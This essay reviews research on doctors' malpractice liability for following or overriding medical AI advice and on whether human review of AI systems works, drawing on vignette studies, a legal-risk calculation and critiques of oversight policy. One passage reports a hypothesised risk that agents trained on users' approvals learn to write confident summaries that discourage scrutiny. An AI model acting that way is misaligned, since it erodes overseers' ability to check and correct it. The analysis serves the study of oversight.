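Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to make doctors afraid to follow unusual advice from an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The second study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side.

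Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose treatment harmed her. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. A physician who rejected the standard dose gave the nonstandard one, and vice versa, so the ratings can be arranged by the treatment the patient received:

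| Dose given | Physician and AI | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Among American adults, disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were rated about equally. The table shows that a physician who rejects such advice loses points for disagreeing but gains about as many for giving standard care.

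The penalty was less consistent in Germany, where physicians clearly applied it only to the nonstandard dose and other adults only to the standard one. It was modest everywhere, since every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same results also give doctors a reason to keep their own ideas to themselves when those ideas differ from the AI's.

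### Liability for following the machine

Doctors can also face lawsuits for accepting wrong advice. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports that a British organization that defends doctors warned that doctors could bear full liability for harm from an AI's mistake. Its examples include a system that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The organization wants British law to treat AI systems as products, so that developers share the liability.

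In the United States, the American Medical Association has called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors.

Protection of this kind could make deference more attractive. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, and the AI is right with probability r. Let F be her chance of losing a lawsuit if she follows the AI and it is wrong, and O her chance if she overrides it and it is right. If a lawsuit is equally likely after either mistake, following is legally safer when:

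r × O > (1 − r) × F

The brain bleed experiment suggests that O is roughly 73 percent and F roughly 50 percent. At those values, following the AI is legally safer whenever it has more than a 41 percent chance of being right, so a doctor who thinks her own answer is somewhat more likely to be right would still reduce her legal risk by following the AI. If a new law cut F to 10 percent and left O unchanged, the threshold would fall to 12 percent. A law that also protected doctors who had good reasons for overriding the AI would avoid this drop.

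### The paperwork of saying no

There is less evidence about the everyday burden on reviewers. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance perspective, advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software, but its list of daily habits mentions only disagreements. In a hypothetical case where a doctor follows that list, rejects ten recommendations a day and takes three minutes to write each note, she has half an hour of daily paperwork that a colleague who accepts everything avoids. The article does not measure how long such notes take.

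Other reviewers face similar burdens. Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip a mandatory investigation, and some of the online workers in Beck and colleagues' study had to enter the correct values.

Chan (2026) points out in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that developers can design both the recommendations and the record on which future liability depends. A system that logs every override but has no field for the doctor's reasons will make her look careless if she turns out to be wrong. If it also stores the diagnosis she entered beforehand and her reasons for it, she can show a court that she considered an alternative.

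### Whether human review is a safeguard at all

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Before the public or its representatives approve a system, Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its form of human review works. In research that Bettelheim cites, people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, which fits Green's point about blame.

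*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who uses an agent has to approve its commands, follow its plan and watch for harm while finishing her own work. The agent produces more text than she can read, and as it takes over the work, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge it.

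Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the AI, though they present this as a risk and have not measured it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

Several proposed measures could help an engineer think of independent alternatives to an AI agent's view. She could record her own view before seeing the agent's, or choose when to see it. At important moments, the system could prompt her to state what evidence would change her mind, or offer several options instead of one. She could also do some of the work regularly without AI to preserve her skill at finding causes.

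Other proposals would have employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep people from reviewing work they would benefit from approving. Employers could also plant known errors and track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, an engineer who knows that her employer counts rejections can reject a few harmless commands to raise her count.

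The position paper tests none of these supports. Its claim that recording an answer first "prevents anchoring bias" is too strong, since people in the heart-sound trial answered first and still gave up correct answers. The evidence that oversight itself erodes skill is also limited. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reports and studies of people who use AI to write or code, and the Polish colonoscopy results have other possible explanations.

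They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorize as its plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because using those explanations requires the same skills that are fading.

Defenders of human review think it can work under the right conditions. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, specialists say that human review depends on "AI literacy, training and authority" and shouldn't be a catchall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that approving every decision becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. It recommends reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, and having staff monitor the rest for exceptions.

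The best support for this side comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers who had information the tool lacked often overrode mistaken scores. An official who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she also has only the information the algorithm used, the authority to reject its recommendations won't help her much.

Testing particular review arrangements could settle much of the dispute, and Green's demand for evidence in advance is persuasive here. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the official has had training and has an override button. An experiment with planted errors can show how often she uses the button correctly. Experimenters can also ask her what she thinks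 the right answer is, to find out whether she has formed a view.
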